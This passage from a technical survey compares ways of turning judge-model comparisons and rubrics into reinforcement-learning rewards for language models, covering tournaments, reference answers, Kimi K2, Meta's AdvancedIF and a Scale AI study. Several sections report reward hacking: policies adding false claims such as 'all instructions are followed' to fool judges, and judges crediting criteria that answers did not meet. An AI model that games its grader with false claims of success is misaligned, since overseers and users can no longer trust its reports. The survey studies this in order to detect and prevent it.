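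Those errors matter more as the policy's answers become more alike. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a group of answers to one question from training, which the judge scored more than once. Scores for the same answer varied about as much as scores for different answers, so a gap between two answers' scores could easily be noise. GRPO amplifies that noise if it divides by the spread of the group's scores.

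Saturation adds to the problem. Yang and colleagues expect a policy to learn easy, stylistic criteria, such as a clear layout, before it learns to use evidence well. If the judge gives one overall rating, a clear layout may push every answer toward the top of the scale, leaving little room to mark differences in how well they use evidence.

### The win-rate reward

The simplest way to turn comparisons into a reward is to compare every rollout with every other rollout in its group and count the wins:

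R_i = (wins of i) / (G − 1)

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group, so G − 1 is the number of opponents each one faces.

Suppose a couple with a baby asks for a one-day plan for Kyoto, and the policy writes four plans. All four are accurate and complete, and the judge gives each of them 9 out of 10. Under absolute grading every advantage is zero. Placed side by side, the plans still differ:

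| Plan | What sets it apart | Absolute score | Wins | Win-rate reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stops close together, time for a nap | 9/10 | 3 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| B | Stops close together, no nap | 9/10 | 2 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| C | Crosses the city twice, no nap | 9/10 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| D | Crosses the city twice, no nap, lunch at three | 9/10 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

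If every comparison has a winner, the average reward in every group is 1/2. Each comparison produces one win, so a group of G answers has G(G − 1)/2 wins in total. Each answer's reward is its number of wins divided by G − 1, so the rewards add up to G/2 and average 1/2. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, a tie counts as a win for neither answer, so ties pull the average below 1/2.

The reward also depends only on order. If the judge's verdicts form a consistent ranking, four answers always receive 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, regardless of how good they are or how much they differ in quality. This helps a policy that starts out weak. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a travel task without first showing it examples of how to do it. The model scored 0 at the start and peaked at 71 percent after 160 training steps.

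Rewarding answers only for their rank also has drawbacks, because it ignores their absolute quality. If all four plans recommend a restaurant that does not exist, the best of them still gets a positive advantage. If the plans are equally good and the judge picks winners by chance, the rewards are as large as if the differences were real. The average reward also stays the same throughout training, so it can't show whether training is working. Yang and colleagues therefore use their tournament reward only to check that the software is working, and measure progress on an outside benchmark.

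### Cutting the number of comparisons

Judging every pair in a group of G answers takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for 4 answers, 28 for 8, 120 for 16, and 2,016 for 64, the group size used in DeepSeekMath. For each comparison, the judge must read two answers, which may be reports of several thousand words. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues tried five kinds of tournament and settled on a knockout with seeding, which works as follows for a group of eight:

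1. The policy writes one answer by always choosing the most probable token. This answer is the *anchor*. The policy samples the other seven with more randomness.
2. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor and gives both answers a score. The anchor's own score is its average over the seven comparisons.
3. The software ranks all eight by these scores and draws up a knockout bracket. The top seed meets the bottom seed, so that two strong answers do not eliminate each other in the first round.
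4. The final ranking follows how far each answer got. Average scores from earlier comparisons decide between answers that went out in the same round.
5. The winner gets a reward of 1, the last answer gets 0, and the others are spaced evenly between them. GRPO then computes advantages in the usual way.

Steps 2 and 3 take seven comparisons each, or 14 in total. If the judge were perfectly consistent, comparing all pairs would give the same rewards.

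The alternatives included ranking by the anchor comparisons alone. This is cheap, but it separates two answers poorly if neither has met the other. A Swiss-system tournament, familiar from chess, pairs answers that have the same record so far and runs for a fixed number of rounds. In double elimination, an answer drops out after two defeats. The researchers trained a policy with each scheme, using groups of eight, and tested it on travel planning:

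| Scheme | Comparisons for 8 answers | Comparisons for 16 answers | Test win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4 |
| Anchor only | 7 | 15 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30 | 30.2 |
| Knockout with seeding | 14 | 30 | 32.5 |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 32.9 |

The test win rate is the share of decided comparisons in which the policy's plan beat a reference plan from a strong commercial model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeding preserves nearly all the accuracy of comparing every pair. But with 250 test questions, a win rate near one third has a standard error of about 3 points, so although all five schemes clearly helped, we can't tell from these figures which is best.

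Yang and colleagues repeat the tournament instead of seeding it. In their basic version, the software shuffles eight answers and pairs them off. The judge picks a winner in each pair, and winners earn a point and advance until one answer remains. That takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons and leaves the answers with 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. Half the answers are tied at zero, even though one that lost to the eventual winner in the first round may be better than most of the others. The software therefore runs the tournament again with new draws and adds up the points. It rescales the totals so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0, then adds a point for following the required format.

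A second version needs only three judge calls per tournament, but in each call the judge reads four answers and picks two.

The number of calls does not reliably predict how long a scheme takes. Up to the first checkpoint, absolute grading needed 8 calls per question and 11.5 hours of training on average. One tournament per question needed 7 calls but took 59.7 hours, three tournaments took 67.8 hours, and comparing all pairs took 88.6 hours. Comparisons are slower partly because the judge reads more text in each one, and in a knockout tournament each round must also wait for the previous round's results.

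### What the tournaments gained

The largest reported gains come from *ArenaRL*, a paper by Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba on the 2026 program of the machine-learning conference ICML. They trained agents, which are models that take several steps and use tools such as web search or route planning before they answer. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, first imitated examples and was then trained with reinforcement learning on travel planning, research reports or writing. The baselines were GRPO and its variant GSPO, both using absolute scores from the same judge and rubrics.

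| Training | Travel, win rate (%) | Research, win rate among finished reports (%) | Research reports finished (%) | Writing, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32 | 72.2 |
| GRPO, absolute scores | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17 | 73.6 |
| GSPO, absolute scores | 17.2 | 25.2 | 21 | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99 | 80.3 |

Absolute scores brought almost no improvement on travel planning, while the tournament more than doubled the win rate. The tournament policy's win rate rose with group size, from 20.8 percent with groups of two to 32.5 with eight and 41.8 with 16. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a better chance of finding a very good answer in a larger group.

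The experiment does not isolate the effect of ranking, however. The tournament judge read the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its final answer, while the baselines' judge read only the answer, so part of the gain may come from this extra information. The two win rates on the research tasks are also hard to compare because most policies often ran out of space before finishing a report. GRPO's 25.2 percent is based on just 17 reports, whereas the tournament policy learned to finish, which is a valuable improvement.

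Qwen3-Max judged answers during training and was also one of the two judges in the travel and research tests, along with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. People agreed with the model-based evaluation in 73.9 percent of cases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains do not come only from adapting to what one judge scores highly. The agreement supports that view but doesn't rule out some adaptation.

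Yang and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because all their methods used the same judge, rubrics and training questions, and differed only in how they turned the judge's feedback into a reward. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote research reports using web search. GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria for each question before training, and these stayed fixed. The judge was a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The test, Deep Research Bench, scores reports for readability, following instructions, comprehensiveness and insight.

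| Reward | Training judge, step 600 | Training judge, step 1,100 | Different judge, step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.13 | – | 14.12 |
| GRPO, one overall score | 38.60 | 32.14 | 30.45 |
| GRPO, weighted criteria | 42.79 | 41.20 | 24.22 |
| GDPO, weighted criteria | 40.61 | 50.71 | 33.53 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 | 35.50 |
| Pairs, 1 tournament | 42.40 | 50.20 | 38.64 |
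| Pairs, 2 tournaments | 51.01 | 52.96 | 42.02 |
| Pairs, 3 tournaments | 52.28 | 47.81 | 38.71 |
| Pairs, 4 tournaments | 46.33 | 55.04 | 43.06 |
| Groups of four, 8 tournaments | 41.17 | 55.09 | – |

The paper's method scored 55.09, which is 4.38 points above the strongest baseline, GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalizes each reward separately and scored 50.71. The paper reports this improvement as 4.52 points, but that is the gap to the 50.57 for all pairs.

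Either figure is probably too favorable, because 55.09 is the best score among ten tournament designs. The ten average 51.8 at that checkpoint, about one point above GDPO, and four of them scored below both GDPO and all pairs. Each design had only one training run, and scores changed a lot between the two checkpoints. The policy trained with three tournaments lost more than 4 points, while the one trained with four gained almost 9.

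The last column of the table is better evidence because a newer Qwen model, which was not used to train these policies, graded the reports from step 600. All four tournament designs beat every baseline, even the design that had trailed all pairs under the training judge. Both judges are Qwen models, so they may share some preferences. Among the absolute methods, the training judge ranked weighted criteria first and the new judge ranked them last, which suggests that the policy trained on weighted criteria had adapted to its training judge.

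GDPO, which uses absolute scores, had caught up with comparing all pairs by step 1,100, so a better way of combining absolute scores may provide some of the benefit that researchers credit to comparison. The differences were small on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. The best absolute method scored 50.55, comparing all pairs scored 51.69, and the tournaments scored between 51.05 and 52.54. Yang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a smaller policy and with another training judge. The best tournaments beat GRPO with weighted criteria by 7 and 8 points in those tests, which did not include GDPO or comparing all pairs.

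Ranking can also serve as a reward where answers are checkable. In the Meta-led paper *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare several answers at once and used its judgments to train a policy. They report better results in mathematics and physics than with a conventional reward model or rule-based checks. A judge trained on the policy's own answers also did better than a larger model that they only prompted.

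### Comparing with a reference answer

Another way to save comparisons is to compare every answer with the same reference. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) picks that reference at random from the group, so a group of eight needs only seven comparisons. An answer gets +1 if it beats the reference in every round of judging and −1 otherwise, and this score is used directly as its advantage. Each answer in a pair is equally likely to be the reference, so wins and losses roughly balance over many draws.

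Drawing a single reference can skew the rewards, though. If the reference is the best of the eight answers, no other answer can beat it, and training makes all the others less likely. If the reference is weak, an answer that narrowly beats it earns as much as the best answer in the group.

In creative writing, policies trained with ordinary reward models often add long explanations of how well the text meets the request, even when it does not. Jia and colleagues trained a judge for this task that writes out principles and a critique before scoring two texts. They report that a policy trained with this judge improved steadily and resisted reward hacking better than one trained with a conventional reward model.

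*Tournament Style RL* instead uses fixed references. Before training, the researchers collect a small set of answers of varying quality and rank them. Each rollout is then compared with every reference, and its reward is the share of these comparisons that it wins. With five references, a group of eight rollouts would need 40 comparisons, more than the 28 needed to compare all pairs, but a group of 16 would need 80 instead of 120.

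With a fixed ladder of references, the average reward is no longer stuck at one half. It rises as the policy improves, so it can show progress. But saturation becomes possible again, because once every rollout beats the top reference, they all receive 1 and GRPO gets no training signal. The method outperformed existing approaches on four subjective tasks and with two models, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons.

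### Criteria written for a single pair

Zhang and colleagues grade with general criteria, and Yang and colleagues with criteria written for each question. Either kind may miss what actually distinguishes two particular answers. The judge in Writing-Zero already writes some of its principles for the pair in front of it. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, take this further and have the judge write new criteria for every pair. The judge first lists the differences between the two answers. It then writes weighted criteria about those differences, following a general guideline that the researchers call a *meta-rubric*. On each criterion it gives a verdict from −2 (clearly worse) to 2 (clearly better), where 0 means that the answers are equal. The software combines the verdicts:

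s = Σ w_k v_k / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k and v_k is the verdict on it. For Kyoto plans A and C, the judge might write three criteria: time for the baby to rest (weight 3), distance traveled (weight 2) and choice of restaurants (weight 1). If A is clearly better on rest, slightly better on distance and slightly worse on restaurants, its score is (3×2 + 2×1 − 1×1)/6, or 1.17.

In training, the system compares each rollout with a reference drawn from the group, as Writing-Zero does, and adds points for requirements that a program can check, such as length. When Jia and colleagues tested the judge, they showed it each pair in both orders and accepted a preference only if the two verdicts agreed. Otherwise they recorded the pair as "same", which makes sense when only the reading order separates the two answers.

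Their tests of the judge help to show where the benefit of pairwise grading comes from. They measured how often several versions of the system agreed with known preferences:

| How the judge grades | RewardBench v2 (%) | PPE, Chinese part (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer on its own | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Criteria written with both answers in view | 88.9 | 80.6 |
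| Differences listed first, then criteria | 90.7 | 82.3 |

A judge that chose its criteria before seeing the two answers did no better than one that graded each answer alone, so the gain came from fitting the criteria to the pair. The quality of the meta-rubric mattered about as much. Replacing the refined version with the researchers' first draft lowered the scores to 85.4 and 74.6.

Policies trained with each method, from the same starting model and on the same data, ranked in the same order. Their average scores over five benchmarks were 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with absolute grading under the meta-rubric, and 71.3 with the full pairwise system. Over two thirds of the gain from 68.4 to 71.3 came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, and the score on another, EQ-Bench, fell by one point.

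### Errors that comparison adds

A judge can strongly prefer answers in a certain position. While preparing data for Writing-Zero, Jia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare 1,000 pairs of texts in both orders. Claude gave the first text the higher score in around 60 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from an unbiased judge. The researchers kept only the 500 pairs for which Claude agreed with the human preference in both orders.

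Zhang and colleagues deal with this by judging each pair in both orders and adding the scores, which doubles the number of judge calls. Yang and colleagues only shuffle the answers, which spreads the bias evenly over the group. The bias then acts as random noise and partly averages out when the tournament repeats.

Verdicts can also contradict each other. A judge may prefer plan A to B, B to C, and C to A. If these three plans make up the group, comparing all pairs gives each plan one win out of two, so GRPO makes no update. A knockout still produces a winner, but the draw determines which plan wins. Such cycles can arise more easily when criteria are written for each pair, since the judge may compare A with B on cost, B with C on pace, and C with A on food. Comparing every answer with a single reference hides any cycles because most pairs are never compared.

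Comparison may also magnify small biases. Suppose the judge slightly favors longer texts. When it grades the four Kyoto plans separately, this preference may be too weak to change any score, and all four still get 9 out of 10. When it compares two nearly equal plans, the same preference can decide the result, so the longest plan may win every match and receive the full reward. Pairwise grading can separate similar answers because it is sensitive to small differences, but that includes irrelevant ones. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi et al., 2025) examines bias under both formats, and Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that the choice of format can substantially affect a judge's reliability.

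*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that a comparison also loses the verdicts on individual criteria. The Open Rubric System partly solves this problem by keeping a verdict for each criterion. Those verdicts are still relative, so a developer can learn that one answer explains a risk better than another but not whether either explanation is adequate. Developers also need absolute verdicts to find and retire the criteria that every answer already meets.

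### When differences are easier to learn than scores

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a mathematical case for learning from differences, but for a narrower problem. A developer already has numerical scores for several answers to each prompt and wants to train a reward model on them. The model can learn to predict either the scores themselves or the difference between two scores for the same prompt.

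Their main assumption is that the expected score has two parts:

r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)

Here x is the prompt and a is the answer. The part f depends on both, and the reward model can represent it. The part b depends only on the prompt and can take any form. For example, it could describe a grader who is stricter on medical questions than on travel questions. Subtracting two scores for the same prompt cancels b, so what remains depends only on f.

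A reward model that has to choose from a finite set of possible functions has a better guaranteed limit on its error when it learns from differences than when it learns from scores. The limit for scores includes a term for how badly the functions fit the scores as a whole, including b, and more data does not remove that term. Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which learning from scores fails and learning from differences succeeds. For linear models, which add up weighted features of the prompt and answer, neither method is always better. Taking differences removes the error due to b but can make the estimate noisier, and when b is small, the added noise may outweigh the error removed.

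These results concern how to train on scores that already exist. They do not cover whether a judge makes fewer mistakes comparing two answers than grading one. They also offer little support for replacing absolute scores within GRPO, because subtracting the group's average already cancels any error shared by every answer to a prompt.

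## Rubric grading in released models (Kimi K2 and Meta's instruction-following work)

Some companies that build large language models have published how they train them with rubrics and pairwise comparisons. Their reports are good evidence of which methods developers use at scale and which exploits they ran into, but weaker evidence that any one method works. A released model combines many changes, and developers seldom retrain it with one change removed or describe failed runs.

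### Kimi K2 as its own judge

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. Its reinforcement learning used programmatic checks for mathematics, code and logic puzzles. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 judged its own answers. Moonshot calls this a *self-critique rubric reward*, and it works as follows:

1. Before reinforcement learning, K2 learns to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
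2. In the role of *actor*, K2 writes several answers to a prompt.
3. In the role of *critic*, K2 compares the answers in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them. The ranking supplies the reward.
4. Throughout training, Moonshot keeps updating the critic on K2's latest answers to prompts that a program can check.

As with the win-rate reward, an answer has to beat others from the same model. Moonshot does not explain how it turns the ranking into a number or how many pairs the critic compares.

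The critic uses three kinds of rubric. *Core* rubrics cover the assistant's general behavior: it should be clear and relevant, converse naturally, and stay objective without flattering the user. *Prescriptive* rubrics are rules against reward hacking. Moonshot's data team wrote the third kind for particular types of instruction. Moonshot can make some criteria mandatory, and the critic weighs the rest itself. This resembles the implicit aggregation that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, and it has the same drawback that nobody can tell which criterion determined the result of a comparison.

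Judges tend to favor their own text, but K2 wrote both answers here, so that bias gives neither an advantage. Shared blind spots are a bigger problem. If K2 has learned something false, it may write it as actor and approve it as critic.

Moonshot updates the critic in step 4 as a safeguard. If a program has confirmed one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the critic can learn to prefer that one. Moonshot claims that this also improves the critic's judgment on subjective tasks and adjusts its standards as the policy changes. Better subjective judgment seems plausible for skills such as following an argument, but it is less obvious that checking equations teaches a model to recognize a good story. Moonshot does not publish a comparison with a critic it did not update.

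K2's update rule uses the group's average reward, as GRPO does, but in a different formula. For each group of answers, training minimizes the average of

(r_i − r̄ − τ log(π(y_i)/π_old(y_i)))²

Here r_i is the reward of answer y_i, r̄ is the group's average reward, and π(y_i)/π_old(y_i) is the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The expression is zero when the logarithm of that ratio equals (r_i − r̄)/τ. With τ = 1, an answer that scores 0.2 above average should become about 1.22 times as likely. A larger τ makes the change smaller. The formula does not divide by the spread of the rewards, so it does not inflate small gaps such as 0.01.

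Moonshot also sampled answers with more randomness early in training and less later, to keep K2 from settling too soon on mediocre strategies. The critic changed during training too, and Moonshot does not report how either change affected the variety of K2's answers.

On July 17, 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers, based on more than 3,000 votes. The ranking reflects the whole model, including its pre-training on 15.5 trillion tokens, so it does not show how much the self-critique reward contributed.

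K2's training also used rubrics to select data. Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot brand, says in its announcement of the model that agents used software tools in simulated tasks. Each task had a rubric, which a judge used to filter the results for high-quality training data. The model imitates the examples that pass, so it can't gradually learn to exploit the judge as it can in reinforcement learning, but any bad example the judge wrongly accepts still gets into the data.

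### K2's rules against praise and self-justification

Moonshot published two prescriptive rules. The first forbids opening an answer with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!" The second forbids any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how well it fulfilled the request, though an answer may still describe what it contains.

Both rules target text that can please a judge without helping the user. The second forbids the behavior that Jia and colleagues saw in policies trained for creative writing.

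Moonshot acknowledges that, as a side effect, the rubrics may favor answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. It attributes this to the prescriptive rules, which penalize self-praise, disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and to the core rubric on clarity, which asks for a single, well-defined answer whenever the user expects a choice. K2 may therefore overstate its certainty, which would be a serious fault in medical advice.

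Neither published rule mentions hedging, so the rules used to train K2 may have been broader than the published wording. Moonshot suggests that later versions could treat calibrated uncertainty more carefully, but does not measure how often K2 was overconfident.

### Meta's all-or-nothing reward

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) report a more controlled experiment, conducted mainly at Meta. They used rubrics to train Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had already released, to follow complicated instructions. They do not say that Meta released the trained version.

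They first built a test of 1,645 conversations, also called AdvancedIF. Human experts wrote the prompts and rubrics, and kept only prompts on which a model had failed. Of the conversations, 402 are single requests with at least six instructions each, 736 depend on instructions from earlier in the conversation, and 507 test whether the model obeys a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. A rubric has up to 20 criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. OpenAI's o3-mini grades the answers. The best model in the paper, GPT-5, passed 77.9 percent.

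The training used a different set of prompts, also written by people, but there were too many for experts to write a rubric for each. He and colleagues therefore trained one copy of Maverick to write rubrics, using thousands of expert examples. They compared its criteria with the experts' using the F1 score. This combines the share of the model's criteria that experts also wrote with the share of the experts' criteria that the model found, and a perfect match scores 1. Training raised the score from 0.64 to 0.79.

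A second copy learned to judge, first by imitating experts' verdicts and explanations on about 5,000 prompts, then through reinforcement learning on about 14,000. In the second stage, it was rewarded for the share of criteria on which its yes-or-no verdict matched the expert's, so a program could compute the reward. The judge's F1 score for agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after imitation and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning, about level with o3-mini's 0.723.

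In one example from the judge's training data, a user wants a list of hikes in the Ozarks, and the rubric has seven criteria. The answer meets six of them but fails the seventh because its headings are bold without also being italic and underlined. He and colleagues tried three rewards, which would treat this answer very differently:

- The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so this answer gets 0.
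- The fractional reward is the share of criteria met, here 6/7, or 0.86.
- The hybrid reward is the average of the other two, here 0.43.

With the all-or-nothing reward, an answer can't make up for a serious omission with easy points, as it could under the weighted sum. But every rollout for a hard prompt may get 0, which leaves the policy without a signal to learn from.

| Reward during training | Complex requests (%) | Earlier instructions (%) | System prompts (%) | Average (%) |
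|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 4 Maverick) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 (55.7 in the paper) |

The all-or-nothing reward improved every category and raised the average by 6.7 points. With this many prompts, a gain of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

The ranking of the other two rewards is doubtful. The paper gives the hybrid reward an average of 55.7, but the hybrid's three category scores average 52.8, which would put it last instead of second. The fractional reward's row may also have two numbers swapped, because it is the only result in the paper where a model does better on instructions from earlier turns than on single requests.

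The test favors the all-or-nothing reward because it scores answers the same way. A policy trained to meet as many criteria as possible might break fewer of users' instructions in total and still pass less often. He and colleagues also suggest that the fractional reward suffers more from errors in individual verdicts. But one wrong verdict on the Ozarks answer would change the fractional reward by only 1/7, while it could change an all-or-nothing reward from 1 to 0. If a judge were right on 95 percent of criteria and its errors were independent, it would get all seven right only about 70 percent of the time.

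The gains were smaller on other tests. On MultiChallenge, a set of 273 long conversations that o3-mini also graded, the score rose from 37.4 to 40.3, a difference of about eight conversations. On IFEval, where a program checks the answers, the score rose from 89.9 to 90.0, though the starting score left little room for improvement.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

In early experiments, He and colleagues saw the policy add sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high rewards. The judge reads the whole answer, so it can treat these claims as evidence that the instructions were followed.

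Training the judge reduced the problem. The paper illustrates this with two policies' answers to a request for a child's party invitation in a dragon's voice with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the original Maverick as judge wrote an invitation, miscounted the exclamation marks, and then kept rewriting the invitation under labels such as "final". It was still revising where the published text breaks off. The policy trained with the improved judge wrote one clean invitation.

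He et al. also added two criteria to every rubric: the answer must be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, with no cut-off sentence at the end. Under the all-or-nothing reward, an answer that fails either one gets no reward. In a fractional version of the Ozarks rubric, which would have nine criteria with these two included, one failure would lower the reward by only a ninth of the maximum.

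In a second example, a kindergarten teacher asks for up to five jokes about the numbers 1 to 10, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. With the added criteria, the policy wrote five jokes and stopped. Without them, it followed each joke with a note on which requirements the joke met, then defended the whole set and began repeating it.

He and colleagues report that the two criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples and don't count how often self-evaluation occurred before and after. The examples also show that a clean answer can still break the instructions. The clean dragon invitation contains ten exclamation marks, twice the limit, and all five clean jokes involve fruit or vegetables. The added criteria removed the policy's false claims of success, but the failures those claims had hidden could remain.

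Moonshot guarded against the same exploit, though it does not say whether K2 ever tried the exploit. When training K2 to follow instructions, Moonshot used programs to check requirements such as length and a judge for those that needed interpretation. It also added a separate check specifically for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, whereas Meta's extra criteria rely on the same judge that the policy is trying to satisfy. Neither company reports how many false claims its safeguard missed.

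### Judges in the reports of 2026

DeepSeek used its own model as a judge before K2 appeared. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 gave itself feedback on open-ended questions and voted over several judgments to make the feedback more reliable. On RewardBench, voting over six judgments raised V3's average score as a grader from 87.0 to 89.6. The largest improvement was in reasoning, from 84.3 to 89.2.

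In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek says it has stopped using conventional reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to check, it uses rubrics and a *generative reward model*, which reasons in text before it grades. The policy itself is the reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek says this makes scoring highly robust and needs few human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to the grading. It gives no comparison with a separate reward model to support these claims.

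V4's benchmark scores can't settle the matter because rubric rewards affected the released model only indirectly. DeepSeek first used GRPO to train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. It then combined more than ten of them by *on-policy distillation*, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. A weakness in one specialist's reward could pass to the final model, or training on the other specialists could reduce its effect.

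Moonshot extended its approach in Kimi K2.5, released in early 2026. Generative reward models now grade coding agents, search agents and the documents or designs the model produces, as well as conversation. They assess qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal in a fine-grained way. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task so that the policy does not overfit to one set of preferences. This is a sensible precaution against reward hacking, but Moonshot has not published a comparison with a single-rubric run.

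K2.5's training also uses a reward that changes on a schedule, though this reward is meant to shorten answers and does not involve rubrics. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, a correct answer that exceeds a length budget receives no reward if the policy already solves the problem often enough. In the second, the budget is lifted. Moonshot introduced the alternation because models trained only under strict budgets failed to make use of extra length on hard problems. In a test on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, the method cut output by 25 to 30 percent with almost no loss of performance. The reported results cover length and accuracy but do not show whether answers stayed varied.

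Rubrics can also grade the individual steps of a long task. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a July report on a small model for agents, describes criteria for judging whether each tool call was correct and whether each turn brought in useful information. The scores penalize repeated errors at the turn where they occur, which gives the policy more precise feedback than a single score at the end of the task. During training, the rate of action errors fell by about 20 percent, and the score on a set of quick validation tasks rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0.

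These figures come from one training run, with no matching run without rubrics. The developers also trained only on relatively easy tasks with few steps, which they report produced larger gains than harder tasks. Some of the five-point rise may therefore come from the choice of tasks. The peak score also overstates the typical score, because scores fluctuated during the run.

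## Gains that stronger judges reject (Scale AI's medical and science runs)

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) counts how often answers fooled the judge, which Moonshot and Meta did not report. The researchers, who include Gunjal of *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model at Scale AI on medical and scientific rubrics, then had three stronger models regrade its answers criterion by criterion.

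Scale AI's medical and science runs had two separate problems. The training judge gave credit for criteria that the answers did not meet. The rubric also left out much of what makes an answer good, so even a judge that applied it well could favor worse answers.

### Four runs and a panel

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its prompts came from RubricHub, a large collection of rubrics that language models wrote with the help of reference answers. A sample of 500 prompts had 12,956 criteria, or about 26 per prompt, compared with 7.5 in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

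Mahmoud and colleagues did four main runs, one with a weak judge and one with a strong judge in each subject. All used GRPO with groups of 16, the same settings and the same grading instructions. To choose the judges, they compared seven candidates' verdicts with the panel's on 1,000 prompts in each subject. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1 percent of verdicts in both subjects, nearly as often as GPT-5. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, also the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*. It agreed on 82.9 percent of verdicts in medicine and 75.8 percent in science, and most of its wrong verdicts were too generous.

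The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three different companies and were not used in the training. It serves as a reference judge, as the gold model did in Gao and colleagues' work, but it gives a verdict on every criterion, so it can show which criteria the training judge got wrong as well as the size of the error.

### The exploitation rate

As training proceeds, the training judge marks more criteria as met. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject.

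Suppose the training judge credits 40 criteria at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) that it did not credit at an earlier one. The panel unanimously accepts 20 of them, splits on 6 and unanimously rejects 14. The exploitation rate counts only the unanimous rejections, so it is 14/40, or 35 percent.

| Subject and judge | Agreement with the panel before training (%) | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit before training (%) | Exploitation rate during training (%) |
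|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | rose from 39 to 65 |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 15 to 21 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8 | 19.8 | rose from 63 to 75 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 5.5 | 19 to 28 |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit was for things that the panel could not find in the answers. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but this share again began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

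Some false credits would occur without any exploitation, because the judge makes mistakes even before training starts. At the start of the medical run, the panel found that about 25 of every 100 criteria were met. At its usual error rates, GPT-4o-mini would miss 7 of those and wrongly credit 10 others, so 10 of its 28 credits, or about 36 percent, would be false. Ordinary mistakes therefore roughly account for the starting rate of 39 percent, but not for the rise to 65 percent.

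For the strong judge in medicine, the same calculation gives 18 percent, within the observed range of 15 to 21, so its false credits may be no more than its usual errors. The estimate is rough because it treats weights as counts. It works less well in science, where it gives 43 percent for the weak judge and 17 percent for the strong one, both below the observed rates.

The exploitation rate is also a share, so it can rise while the number of false credits falls. If the judge later starts to credit only 20 criteria and the panel rejects 13 of them, the rate is 65 percent, with one fewer false credit than the 14 in the earlier example. A rising rate can mean that the policy is exploiting the judge in more ways or that it has run out of real improvements to make.

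### How the judge went wrong

For each false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the criterion and the explanations from both sides, and asked for one sentence on what the training judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types. Most fell into three types, illustrated below with one criterion from the rubrics and invented answers. The criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

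- **Partial satisfaction.** An answer states that plasma increases more than red cells but never mentions dilution. The judge finds one part of the criterion and gives full credit.
- **Implicit content taken as explicit.** An answer says that mild anemia is common in pregnancy and usually harmless. The judge knows that dilution is the usual reason and credits the answer as if it had given that reason.
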